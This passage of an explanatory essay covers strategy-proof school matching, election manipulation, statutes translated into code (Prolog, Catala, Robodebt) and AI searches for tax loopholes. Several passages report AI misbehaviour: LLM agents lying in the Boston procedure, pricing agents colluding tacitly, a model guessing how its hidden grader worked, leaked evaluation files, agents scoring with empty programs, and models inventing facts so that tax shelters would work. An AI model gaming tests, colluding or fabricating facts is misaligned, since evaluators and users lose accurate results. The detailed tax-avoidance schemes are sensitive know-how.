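Another strategy-proof procedure, top trading cycles, lets pupils trade priorities and would make the swap. In *The Boston Public School Match*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues recall asking the committee whether anyone would mind if two pupils traded in this way. Because both procedures are provably strategy-proof, the choice between them had to rest on other grounds. A local task force had recommended top trading cycles, but Payzant argued that some priorities, such as the one for siblings, belong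 to a particular school and should not be tradable, and Boston chose deferred acceptance.

Deferred acceptance also protects only the side that applies. In the example without Olivia, suppose each school ranks applicants itself. Ash prefers Noah to Maya, and Birch prefers Maya to Noah. Maya applies to Ash and Noah to Birch, and both get in. But if Ash falsely declares Maya unacceptable, she applies to Birch, which drops Noah to admit her. Noah then applies to Ash, which gets the pupil it wanted. No stable procedure can prevent such gains for schools that admit many pupils. This matters little in Boston, because the city sets the priorities, but it could matter in New York, where high schools took part in ranking applicants.

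### Elections

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on how far elections can resist gaming, in work published in 1973 and 1975. Their theorem covers any voting rule that asks each voter for a complete ranking of the candidates, accepts every possible ranking, and picks a single winner without using chance. If at least three candidates can win and the rule is strategy-proof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins, whatever the other voters submit.

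Each condition is necessary. A majority vote between two candidates is strategy-proof, and so is letting one randomly drawn ballot decide the election.

Instant-runoff voting, which Australia uses for its House of Representatives, meets all the conditions and is no dictatorship, so some voter must sometimes gain by lying. Under this rule, the candidate with the fewest first places drops out, and the ballots for that candidate pass to the next name on them, until someone has a majority. Suppose nine club members elect a chair:

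| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Adams | Baker | Clark |
| 3 | Clark | Baker | Adams |
| 2 | Baker | Adams | Clark |

Baker drops out first, both of Baker's ballots pass to Adams, and Adams beats Clark by six votes to three. This is the worst result for Clark's supporters. If just one of them puts Baker first, Adams has four votes, Baker three and Clark two. Clark then drops out, Clark's two remaining ballots pass to Baker, and Baker beats Adams by five votes to four.

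The theorem does not rule out deferred acceptance for pupils because the model restricts their preferences. The outcome of a school procedure is a complete assignment of pupils to schools. With three pupils and three schools that have one place each, there are six possible assignments, and the theorem would apply if pupils could rank those six in any order. But the model assumes that Maya cares only about her own school, so she is indifferent between the two assignments that send her to Ash, and likewise for Birch and Cedar. This excludes most of the rankings that the theorem needs. No such restriction is available in an election, because everyone gets the same chair. The assumption that pupils care only about their own school does not fit every family, such as one that wants twins at the same school.

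### Is it too hard to work out the lie?

Even if voters can sometimes gain by lying in every reasonable election, they may be unable to work out which lies would help. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) traces a large body of research on this possible safeguard back to *The computational difficulty of manipulating an election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989). A voter can rank five candidates in 120 ways, and 20 candidates in more than two quintillion. Under some voting rules, finding a ranking that elects a chosen candidate is NP-hard, so no known method is quick in every case as the number of candidates grows.

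Proving that manipulation is computationally hard in the worst case gives weak protection, because it can be hard in a few contrived elections and easy in ordinary ones. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, proved that with three candidates even a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended an earlier version of this result to four or more candidates, on the condition that the rule treats all candidates alike. They concluded that computational hardness cannot hide manipulations completely. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011) removed the condition that candidates be treated alike.

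These theorems assume that every ranking is equally likely, and the probabilities they guarantee are tiny. For nine voters and four candidates, the minimum in the last theorem is below one in 10<sup>200</sup>. The theorems still rule out protection like that of a good cipher, because the minimum falls only as a fixed power of the number of voters and candidates, and such protection would require the chance of successful manipulation to fall much faster. They do not show how often voters gain by lying in real elections.

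Holliday and colleagues trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks saw only partial information, such as which candidate would beat which in a two-way vote. For two of the three ways of generating voters' preferences, they learned to profit from manipulating the Nanson rule, which is NP-hard to manipulate. Instant runoff resisted manipulation by the networks fairly well, although a voter who knew every other ballot could often have exploited it.

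A laptop can try all 120 rankings of five candidates in a fraction of a second, so the protection that Bartholdi and colleagues had in mind no longer works, at least for committees. Voters still do not know each other's ballots, though an AI that could predict a committee's votes well would weaken that protection. In an election with thousands of voters, a single ballot also almost never changes the result, and such an AI would not change that.

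### AI agents as applicants and voters

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, put language models in the position of the Boston parents. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents applied for five places on behalf of five applicants, with full information about everyone's preferences. In two settings taken from an earlier experiment with people, the agents submitted their true ranking under deferred acceptance 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for the people. Under the Boston procedure, the agents often submitted false rankings, and those that did tended to get a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest.

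The agents did worse when lying could help them but was hard to get right. Many of their lies backfired in a variant of deferred acceptance that gives up strategy-proofness to recover some of the lost swaps. GPT-5.2 also lied more when the researchers described the procedure as a job market than when they described it as school admissions. Some agents named the procedure and its best strategy in their reasoning although the instructions mentioned neither, so part of their honesty may come from textbooks in their training data.

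In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models, chosen because they still made mistakes. Under deferred acceptance, the models ranked 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order on average, although they had nothing to gain from it. A short note explaining that "rejections only redirect, never eliminate" cut this to 0.2%, whereas asking the models to plan through the rounds made them do worse. The errors look more like misunderstanding than attempts to game the system, and better models should make fewer.

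This strengthens the case for what Boston did. If every family had a capable agent, the old procedure might have become fairer between clever and naive parents, but the city would have learned even less from the lists about which schools people wanted.

There is less to report on elections. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 600 five-voter elections, half of which a given voter can manipulate, but reports no results for language models yet. As a baseline, in the instant-runoff elections where a voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, a ballot filled in at random produces a gain 30% of the time. An agent that can write a short program to try every ballot will always find the best one.

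### Moves that the proofs leave out

A proof of strategy-proofness shows only that a single participant cannot gain by submitting a false ranking, and it takes everything else as given. The proof for deferred acceptance, for instance, assumes families can list as many schools as they like. If a city adopts deferred acceptance but keeps a limit of five schools, a family whose five favourites are all popular must again weigh its chances of admission when choosing which schools to list.

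The priorities are also taken as given. Suppose Olivia's parents rank the schools honestly but register her at her grandmother's address, which is near Birch. Olivia now has priority there, and her lottery number beats Maya's. Deferred acceptance runs as before until Olivia applies to Birch, which this time drops Maya for her. Olivia gets her second choice instead of her third, and Maya ends up at Cedar. In most cities, giving a false address would be a breach, and an official can check the address by asking for a gas bill. Renting a room near Birch for the month of registration might be an exploit, and this check would not catch it because the family would have a genuine bill.

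Proofs that a voting rule resists gaming assume a fixed list of voters. In a majority vote between two candidates, voters gain nothing by choosing the one they like less, but they do gain by voting twice. A town can prevent most double voting with an electoral register, but an online poll with free accounts can't, and a program can open accounts far faster than a person can.

Collusion is harder to prevent. Olivia ends up at Cedar whether or not she applies to Ash, but her application to Ash sends Maya to Birch and Noah to Ash. If she ranked Cedar first, Maya and Noah would both get their first choice, so their parents could pay hers to do it. By a stronger theorem about deferred acceptance, no group of pupils can all get places they prefer by lying together. The theorem doesn't rule out this deal because it covers only school places, and Olivia's gain would be money.

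An AI assistant that advised all three families could see this opportunity without anyone proposing a bribe. The families may not even need to share an adviser. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, points to pricing software agents that come to charge more than competitive prices without communicating or being instructed to collude. Classical definitions of group strategy-proofness do not cover this kind of collusion, because they describe people who agree on a lie.

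## Benefits and tax calculations, where statutes have been turned into code

Boston's procedure for assigning school places fits on half a page, so mathematicians could prove things about it. Tax and benefits law runs to thousands of pages of prose, which must be translated into code before the same can be done. Governments have been writing such code for decades, because no agency can calculate millions of tax bills by hand.

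Translating statutes into code often goes wrong. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes the French army's payroll, which has to combine 174 bonuses and supplements. The army scrapped its payroll software after three attempts to modernise it. The software had sent some military families a pay cheque for three cents. In the United States, a programming error at the Internal Revenue Service left nearly a million people with the wrong Covid-19 relief payment or none. The law entitled these people to the correct amount, but in practice what they received depended on the program.

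### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes an early attempt to translate most of a statute into code. The British Nationality Act 1981 sets out who is a British citizen. The researchers, at Imperial College London, chose it partly because it was largely self-contained and so new that courts had not yet interpreted it. In the summer of 1983, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages into about 500 rules without a lawyer's help. The team ran 150 of these rules on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The untranslated pages mostly dealt with criminal offences, amendments to other laws and decisions left to a minister.

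The rules were in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, in which a programmer writes statements of the form "A if B and C". The Act's first clause becomes, roughly:

*x* acquires British citizenship on date *y* if

- *x* was born in the United Kingdom on *y*,
- *y* is 1 January 1983 or later, and
- on *y*, a parent of *x* was a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom.

To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards. It finds a rule with that conclusion, checks each condition in turn, and asks the user when no rule supplies the answer. The user can ask why a question matters and see the rule behind it.

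Sadri repeatedly had to revise earlier rules to account for later sections of the Act. One section provides that a man is the father only of his legitimate children, and another that parents can make a child legitimate by marrying after the birth. A man could therefore become a child's legal father after the birth, so Sadri had to change "parent" to "parent on a given date" in every rule that used the word.

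Negation caused the most trouble. Prolog treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails, which programmers call negation as failure. This suits exceptions, because the general rule should apply unless someone can show that an exception does. But the method is safe only if the program has all the relevant facts, because it treats any missing fact as false.

The Act's clause on abandoned babies shows the danger. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, a program that relies on negation as failure finds no qualifying parent, takes this as proof of the contrary and denies the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of what Parliament intended. The researchers therefore made the program deny citizenship under this clause only if the user has identified both parents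 and confirmed that neither qualified. They also noticed that the Act has no provision for cases where somebody traces the parents years later and neither qualified, which leaves the child's citizenship without a basis.

The Act leaves some terms undefined, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program attached these to its answers as conditions, for example "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". Where a minister had discretion to relax a requirement, the programmer wrote a second rule with the extra condition that the minister had decided to do so. The program therefore codified how the Act's conditions fit together, but a person still had to judge whether someone met the vague ones.

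### Leith's objection

Philip Leith, a computer scientist who had moved to a law school, attacked the whole approach in 1986, and he looks back on the dispute in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010). He objected mainly that the law has no agreed core of meaning for a programmer to write down. Coding a text fixes one interpretation of it, while lawyers and judges go on reinterpreting the words. A barrister who worked on licensing cases told Leith and a colleague that courts had ruled on every word of the statute, yet businesses with money at stake still argued over every tiny point. Leith thought it ludicrous to imagine opposing sides in court each presenting a printout in its own favour.

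Sergot accepted in 1991 that a program encoding the law represents one chosen, unambiguous reading of its legal sources. The disagreement was about whether this makes the program useless, and that depends on who uses it. Barristers offer rival readings in contested cases, but a benefits office has to treat a million claimants alike, most of whom will never see a judge. It needs a single reading whether or not it uses a computer. For such an office, Leith's objection is a good reason to let people see and challenge the chosen reading, but not a reason to do without a program.

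Leith also pointed out that hardly anyone used the legal expert systems of the 1980s, partly because their designers had never asked lawyers what they needed.

### Catala and the sale of a home

Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala, a programming language for statutes, in collaboration with the lawyers Sarah Lawsky and Liane Huttner. Statutes usually state a general rule first and then its exceptions, sometimes pages later. In many programming languages, the programmer has to put the most specific case first, which makes the code hard to compare with the law. Catala keeps the order of the statute and calculates each value as follows:

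1. Check all the exceptions to the general rule.
2. If exactly one applies, use its value.
3. If none applies, use the general rule, provided its own conditions hold.
4. If two or more apply and the code does not rank them, stop and report a conflict.

A conflict means that either the programmer has made a mistake or the statute contradicts itself, and a person has to find out which.

The code for each paragraph of law appears directly below that paragraph, and a lawyer and a programmer write the code together. At French agencies, lawyers normally write a specification in prose and programmers code from it, often without looking at the statute again. Staff at one agency told Merigoux and colleagues that these specifications were often so unclear that programmers spent hours on the phone to the lawyers.

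Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which covers the profit from selling a home, shows how the method works. In simplified form, its main rules are:

- The gain is free of tax if the seller owned the home, and used it as their principal residence, for at least two of the five years before the sale.
- The tax-free amount cannot exceed $250,000.
- For a married couple filing a joint tax return, the limit is $500,000 if at least one spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the residence test, and neither has used this relief for another sale in the past two years.
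- For other couples filing jointly, the limit is the sum of what each spouse could have claimed if unmarried.
- An unmarried widow or widower who sells within two years of the death keeps the $500,000 limit if the couple qualified for it just before the death.

If G is the gain and M the limit, the taxable part is G − min(G, M). For a gain of $400,000:

| Seller | Limit | Taxable gain |
|---|---|---|
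| Single person | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Couple, qualifying joint return | $500,000 | $0 |
| Couple, joint return, one spouse moved in a year ago | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Widow, one year after her husband's death | $500,000 | $0 |

In Catala, the two main limits look roughly like this:

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
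```

If the programmer forgets the word "exception", both definitions apply to a qualifying couple, and the program stops with an error instead of picking one.

Writing even the first sentence of section 121 as code required decisions. A tax regulation defines "2 years" as 730 days. The statute only implies that the two years of ownership and the two years of residence need not overlap, but the code has to state this. The code does not determine what counts as a principal residence. If a taxpayer spends four nights a week in a city flat and three in a country house, someone has to decide which is the principal residence before entering any dates.

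Merigoux and colleagues coded about 15% of section 121 in four two-hour sessions. They expect a small team could code the entire Internal Revenue Code in a few years. Their estimate is a large extrapolation from part of one section, although a lawyer on the project considered that section one of the hardest in the Code.

They also proved mathematically that the most delicate step in converting Catala into ordinary code preserves its meaning. But the proof covers a simplified core of the language and takes the Catala text as its starting point. People still have to check that text against the statute, which is hard. In a small trial, 18 law students with no programming experience read part of the section 121 code, where the researchers had deliberately reversed a comparison sign. After a short question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what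 the law said, but only two of the seven had spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging for people who had known the language for two hours. It also shows that a lawyer's certification of the code may be unreliable without proper training.

A correct translation reproduces the statute's loopholes too. Landlords used to be able to move into a house they had rented out for years, live there for two years and then sell it with the full relief. Congress patched this in 2008 by taxing the part of the gain that corresponds to time after that year when the house was not the seller's main home. The patch is in paragraph (b)(5), and the code that Merigoux and colleagues wrote stops at (b)(4), so it would still give such a landlord the full relief. (Once a tax law is in code, a program can also search it for loopholes like this one, which the next section covers.)

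### French family benefits

Merigoux and colleagues also coded the whole calculation of French family benefits in about 1,500 lines, including the text of 27 articles of the Social Security Code. The amount a family receives depends on the number and ages of the children, the household's income, where the family lives and who has custody.

They compared their results with the government's online simulator and found no differences in their test cases. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they also read its source code, which was public as part of the OpenFisca project. They found that it was missing a rule exempting families with one child in France's overseas territories from the income cap. OpenFisca's programmers corrected the omission once they heard about it.

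The researchers found this error, which their test cases had missed, without having to prove a theorem. They had just worked through every article of the law, so they knew what the code should contain, and they could check because the code was public.

The French tax administration maintains a much larger program. Merigoux and other researchers found that its income tax calculation took about 80,000 lines of code, written in a language the administration had invented, in a system dating from 1990. They wrote a new compiler, Mlang, which turns this code into a program that modern computers can run. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reports that Mlang's results matched all 476 usable cases for 2018 in the administration's private tests. Because Mlang works from the old code, it modernises the software without making it easier to compare with the statute.

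### Writing laws with the computer in mind

Some governments have tried to make new laws easier to code, an approach known as rules as code. In 2018 a New Zealand project called Better Rules brought policy officials, legal drafters and programmers together to rework existing laws on property tax rebates and holiday pay as prose and code at the same time. New South Wales published its 2020 regulation on raffles and other community gaming as code alongside the usual text, and a charity can answer a few questions online to find out whether it needs a permit.

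Denmark has gone further by requiring its ministries, since July 2018, to assess whether officials could administer each new bill digitally. The guidelines favour objective criteria over discretion. This changes what the law requires as well as how drafters write it. A bill written for a computer will tend to use the number of children in a family, which a computer can count, rather than hardship, which it cannot assess. Hart's point about the park applies here too, because the drafters settle in advance some cases they have never thought about.

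### Can language models do the translation?

Coding a statute by hand takes highly paid people a lot of time, so researchers have tried using language models. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which GPT-4.1, given a few examples, translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of the code it produced was syntactically valid.

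Code is syntactically valid if it follows the grammar of the programming language, even if it misstates the law. If a model wrote the limit in section 121 as $25,000, the program would still run, but it would calculate our single seller's tax on $375,000 instead of $150,000. The reversed comparison sign that most of the confident law students missed was also valid code.

Heydari and Leowald propose a stricter automatic check, which would also test whether the rules conflict and whether every input produces an answer. A program that passes is guaranteed to give results that follow from the rules as the model wrote them, but the model may still have written the wrong rules. They also want to reward models during training for writing code that passes, which seems risky. Like the agents that collected points for empty programs in the smart contract tests, a model might learn to leave out the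 awkward parts of a statute, since a shorter set of rules has fewer chances to conflict.

One possible safeguard is to have models translate the same text several times and compare the results. Heydari and Leowald point to work outside law that achieved 99% soundness this way. Comparison reveals random errors but not a misreading that all the translations share.

Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) divided the work differently in *Machina Pauliana*. They modelled a Dutch rule that lets the person winding up a bankrupt company's affairs cancel certain earlier deals, such as a director's purchase of the company car just before the collapse. They wrote the Catala code by hand, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar, and left the vague terms as yes-or-no inputs for language models to fill in after reading similar past judgments. In a test on ten cases, the system handled most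 of the criteria reasonably well, but it struggled to decide whether the parties knew, or ought to have known, that a deal would harm creditors. Such a system applies the coded rules exactly as written, but it codifies the law only partly, because a language model still has to judge the vague terms in place of a person.

### Testing the rules against what happened

Researchers usually grade machine-written legal code against answers from someone who has read the same law, so a model is marked correct when it makes the same mistake as the grader. In November 2026 Bae published a test that avoids this problem by using records the grader did not write.

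The question was whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium-sized enterprise on a given date. The status brings tax, loan and procurement benefits, and the rules for it are spread over a statute, a decree, the decree's annexes and the transitional clauses of amendments. Listed companies state their status in their annual reports, which gave Bae 10,901 yearly answers from 1,677 companies for 2015 to 2023. Bae wrote one program by hand and had language models write others. These are the average results for the main model, Gemini 3.8 Flash:

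| Program | Agrees with Bae's own program | Agrees with company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bae's own | – | 89.1% |
| Gemini, given exactly the relevant provisions | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Gemini, given only today's law | 94.5% | 86.3% |
| Gemini, given no law | 93.9% | 86.6% |

The best programs are almost perfect when judged by Bae's reading, but they are wrong in about one case in nine when judged by the company reports, as is Bae's own program. Giving Gemini the relevant provisions raised its score by five points against Bae's reading but by only 2.4 against the company reports. Supplying only today's law worked no better than supplying no law, probably because many of the cases depended on a transitional clause that had since expired.

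The company reports are not fully reliable either. Each company judges its own status, and some seem to repeat last year's sentence without checking. When Bae examined a sample of 60 disagreements, about a third pointed to ownership rules that the program had left out and about a quarter to events before the data began. The programs may therefore have applied the rules they did cover more accurately than 89% suggests.

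Bae's hardest problem was a clause with two possible meanings. A 2014 amendment let companies that exceeded new size limits keep their status until 31 March 2018. It also barred them from the three-year grace period that other growing companies get, but did not make clear whether the bar continued after that date. Bae wrote the program as if it did. The two readings give different answers in 189 cases. The company reports fit Bae's reading in 130 of them and the other reading in 59. Bae found no court or ministry decision on the point. An official could refer the question to a superior, but a programmer has to choose a reading before a function that returns yes or no can run.

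Some of the models' behaviour was closer to gaming the test than to reading the law. In a side test on German hospital rules, one response included notes guessing how the hidden program Bae might be using to grade it worked. Bae also had to discard a first round of results after finding the names of evaluation files in 33 of the 78 logs.

### Where the discretion goes

Lawsky, the tax lawyer whose work on the logic of statutes inspired Catala, argues that formalisation moves discretion rather than removing it. Without code, officials and judges interpret an unclear provision as cases arise, and they may reach different answers. When a programmer and a lawyer code the provision, they choose one interpretation in advance for everyone.

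These decisions can be tiny. The Dutch bankruptcy rule makes it easier to cancel deals from the year before the bankruptcy, so Boven and colleagues had to decide which date is one year before 29 February, and they chose 28 February. Other decisions have large consequences. Bae mentions an Australian experiment in which legally trained people coded the same copyright law and produced different results unless they first agreed on the key terms. Bae also cites a study of the Italian electoral law in which the 2022 votes gave seats in parliament to different people depending on how the text was read.

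Moving discretion from officials to programmers has advantages. People in the same position get the same answer, and if the code is public, anyone can find the decision and dispute it, as the French researchers did with OpenFisca. But a programmer's misreading of the law affects everyone whose case the code decides, while an official's affects only the people whose cases they handle.

### Robodebt

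Australia's Robodebt programme is the best-known example of this danger. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm at scale without adequate legal control. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared what people on benefits had reported earning with their tax records, and demanded money back from those it thought it had overpaid. The law based each payment on a person's income in that fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. The software divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

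Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $200. (The real rates were more complicated.) A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights and correctly receives $600 in each.

Her income for the year is $26,000, so averaging gives $1,000 for every fortnight. On that income, the benefit would be $600 − ½ × ($1,000 − $200) = $200. The program calculates that she was overpaid $400 in each of 13 fortnights and owes $5,200, when she actually owes nothing.

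Averaging is accurate for somebody who earns the same amount all year. But people tend to claim benefits when their work stops or becomes irregular, so the method was least reliable for the people it was used to check. Those who disputed a debt often had to find payslips from years earlier, although the department had previously been responsible for getting the figures from employers.

The legal test would have been easy to codify, because it needs only arithmetic on each fortnight's income. The government did not have those figures, so its program applied a different test using the figures it had. The toy lending contract had the same fault, and in both cases a proof that the program did what its programmers intended would have succeeded.

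From 2017, tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the program continued unchanged. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In May 2020 it announced that it would refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million.

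## Tax law, where AI searches for loopholes and courts look past the text

Robodebt went wrong because its program departed from the law. A program that follows tax law exactly can still be exploited, because people with good advisers can arrange their affairs to fit the text. Most tax systems therefore do not rely on detailed rules alone. In many countries a court can refuse a tax advantage to a transaction that satisfies every rule but has no purpose except to save tax.

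Nobody knows how much governments lose to such exploits. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, write that tax-minimisation schemes cost the US government over $600 billion a year. But the official estimate they cite is of the "tax gap", the tax that people owed and did not pay, so it mainly counts breaches of tax law rather than the use of loopholes.

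AI can search tax law for loopholes in a formal model that somebody has coded by hand, or it can read the law as text. (A third way, training a model until it finds loopholes by itself, comes up in the section on SocioHack.)

### Searching a model of the law

From about 2000 to 2020, multinational companies avoided billions of dollars in tax with a structure known as the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich. A group put its patents in a company registered in Ireland whose managers worked from Bermuda. Ireland followed old British court decisions that treated a company as resident where its managers ran it, so it did not tax this one, and Bermuda had no corporate income tax. The group's companies in other countries paid royalties to use the patents. Germany could have taxed the royalties if a German company had paid them directly to the company run from Bermuda. The German company instead paid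 a Dutch company in the same group, because a European directive exempts royalties between related companies inside the European Union from this tax. The Netherlands did not tax the royalties that the Dutch company passed on.

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, used this structure to test a program that looks for loopholes. They coded parts of the company and tax law of several countries as something like a board game:

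- A state of the game is a list of facts, such as where each company is based, where its managers work, who owns it, and who owns or licenses the patent.
- A move changes the facts. The player can set up a subsidiary, license the patent to another company in the group, or transfer the patent once. Each move carries a reference to the law that allows it.
- The payoff is the group's profit after tax, less the cost of setting up the structure.

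The researchers assumed that the group would earn $700 million a year in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland if it had a company in each country with the right to use the patent. It would have no sales in Bermuda. The patent's owner could charge a licensee 90% of the licensee's revenue, and a licensee could charge the same share to a company it sublicensed the patent to.

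The table follows the German revenue through the structure. The tax rates, 30% in Germany and 25% in the Netherlands, are only for illustration.

| Company | Receives | Pays on as royalties | Keeps | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | $300m | $270m | $30m | $9m |
| Dutch | $270m | $243m | $27m | $6.75m |
| Irish, run from Bermuda | $243m | – | $243m | $0 |

The group pays $15.75 million. Without the royalties it would have paid $90 million on the same sales to the same customers.

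The search relies on this comparison. Any structure that covers all four countries has the same sales, so the choice of structure should make little difference to profit after tax. The program sampled thousands of sequences of moves, including many mediocre ones for comparison, and Fratrič and colleagues ranked the complete structures from most to least profitable. Profit would be almost constant across the ranking in a system without loopholes, but it fell in steps, each separating one family of tax plans from the next.

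The researchers then counted which laws each family used. The most profitable family applied two provisions of Dutch tax law about 2.9 times per plan, while no other family applied them more than 0.6 times, and this difference exposed the Dutch sandwich. The evidence for the Irish half was less clear. The British rule on where a company belongs appeared in 18% of the moves in the top family and between 9% and 14% in the others, a difference the researchers thought too weak to identify a loophole. They had to run a second program, which learned rules for telling the most profitable structures from the rest. Its strongest rules described an Irish company run from Bermuda that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which then licensed it to the others.

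Of the structures these rules flagged, 83% were among the most profitable. The paper also reports that the rules caught 99% of the profitable structures, but its combined score is correct only if two labels were swapped and the true share is 67%.

The program rediscovered a scheme that the researchers already knew, and they had coded the laws it depends on. It could not have found a loophole in a law they had left out. Coding statutes takes a lot of expert time, as the previous section described, and the researchers also name it as their greatest difficulty. The flat-line test also cannot distinguish a loophole from a tax relief that the legislature intended. If Ireland offered a generous tax credit for research, structures that used it would stand out in the same way, and someone would have to decide whether to treat them as loopholes.

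About a decade earlier, in 2015 and 2016, Erik Hemberg and colleagues simulated tax avoidance by modelling schemes and audit policies that evolve against each other. The models kept and recombined the sequences of transactions that saved tax without attracting an audit, and the audit policies that caught avoidance schemes. They also covered only a few sections of tax law.

A formal model can also reveal where a statute can be read in two ways. Lawsky found an example in section 121, the tax relief for home sellers. A husband has owned and lived in a house for years. His wife moves in when they marry, and a year later they sell because her job has moved. The statute scales down the limit on tax-free gain for people who have to sell early, but it is unclear which limit it scales down for this couple. On one reading, each spouse has a separate limit, $250,000 for him and half of that for her,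 for a total of $375,000. On the other, the couple's limit is $500,000. If their gain is $450,000, they owe tax on $75,000 under the first reading and on nothing under the second.

Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, asked GPT-4o to find this conflict, and it succeeded with only one of three prompting methods. A Prolog program flagged the conflict reliably, but its task was easier because the researchers had already supplied both readings. The conflict does no harm in practice, because a Treasury regulation sets the figure at $375,000.

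### Reading the law as text

In *Shelter Check* (2022), Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek proposed a system that would find tax-minimisation strategies early enough for Congress or the Treasury to shut them down. They rejected hand-coding, which they said would be "prohibitively expensive" for the whole of tax law (Route Fifty, *AI project targets hidden tax shelters*, 2023). Instead, language models would read the statutes, regulations and court decisions as they stand, and other models would try out combinations of facts and laws.

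To measure how close the models were to this, the same three researchers built a dataset of 36 known strategies. Most come from the Internal Revenue Service's public list of abusive transactions. The IRS deliberately leaves out details that would help imitators, so a tax lawyer had to reconstruct the steps, which took at least nine hours per strategy. Many such lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour.

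Ten of the strategies postpone tax, and five shift income to someone who pays less tax. The other 21 use the wording of the law to avoid tax altogether, which the researchers call legal cleverness. Economists' models of tax avoidance can't easily represent these 21, so a system that reads text is most useful for them.

Each entry contains the relevant law, the background facts, the goal, the steps and a legal analysis. In the first strategy, a foreigner owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. The goal is for an American to claim the $80 loss, using a trust that the American has the power to empty. Each entry also has a broken version with one step changed. In the broken version of this strategy, the foreigner gets that power instead, and the American has no loss to claim.

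Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked models whether each strategy was correct, meaning that it would succeed under the law, and whether it was viable, meaning that the taxpayer had at least a reasonable basis for it. A US taxpayer who discloses a strategy with a reasonable basis can often avoid a penalty even if the strategy fails in court, so many taxpayers settle for a viable strategy and hope that nobody audits them.

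| Strategies accepted, out of 36 | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working version, as viable | 35 | 35 | 34 | 36 |
| Working version, as correct | 26 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Broken version, as viable | 12 | 20 | 14 | 31 |
| Broken version, as correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

A tax lawyer would have rejected every broken version on both questions. The three zeros are weak evidence about the models, because the researchers rewrote the broken steps until those three models no longer called any of them correct. When given early drafts of the steps, the models had invented facts that would let a broken strategy work. The 12, 20 and 14 are more informative. An agency that used these models to screen ideas would waste its lawyers' time on strategies with no chance of success, although this might not matter to a promoter who needs only one good idea.

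The models were mediocre at inventing tax strategies. When the researchers blanked out one step of a strategy, the best models restored it in slightly over half of cases. When the researchers supplied only the law, the facts and the goal, o1-preview produced a fully working strategy 11 times out of 36, and Claude 3.5 did so 7 times. The models were also unreliable at grading each other's strategies. Claude 4 graded half of them higher than the tax lawyer did and never gave a zero.

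These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors would probably do better. A September 2026 test on a related task suggests that part of the problem is how people ask the question. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) added contradictions to simple American tax cases, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately. The four models that were best at calculating tax gave the same answer as they had without the contradiction 63% to 76% of the time. When asked to check the facts instead, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. A contradiction in the facts is easier to spot than a flaw in a tax shelter, but the result suggests that a search should use separate model calls to invent strategies and to attack them.

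### A strategy from o1-preview

One of o1-preview's working strategies appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which is a pool of money that a bank invests for several clients, and a straddle, which is a pair of opposite bets in which one gains about as much as the other loses. For example, a taxpayer might have a 90% share in the fund when one bet is down $10 million and the other is up $10 million.

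| Step | Taxpayer's share | Taxpayer's result for tax | Other investors' result for tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund closes the losing bet | 90% | $9m loss | $1m loss |
| The others pay in more money | falls to 10% | – | – |
| The fund closes the winning bet | 10% | $1m gain | $9m gain |
| Total for the year | | $8m loss | $8m gain |

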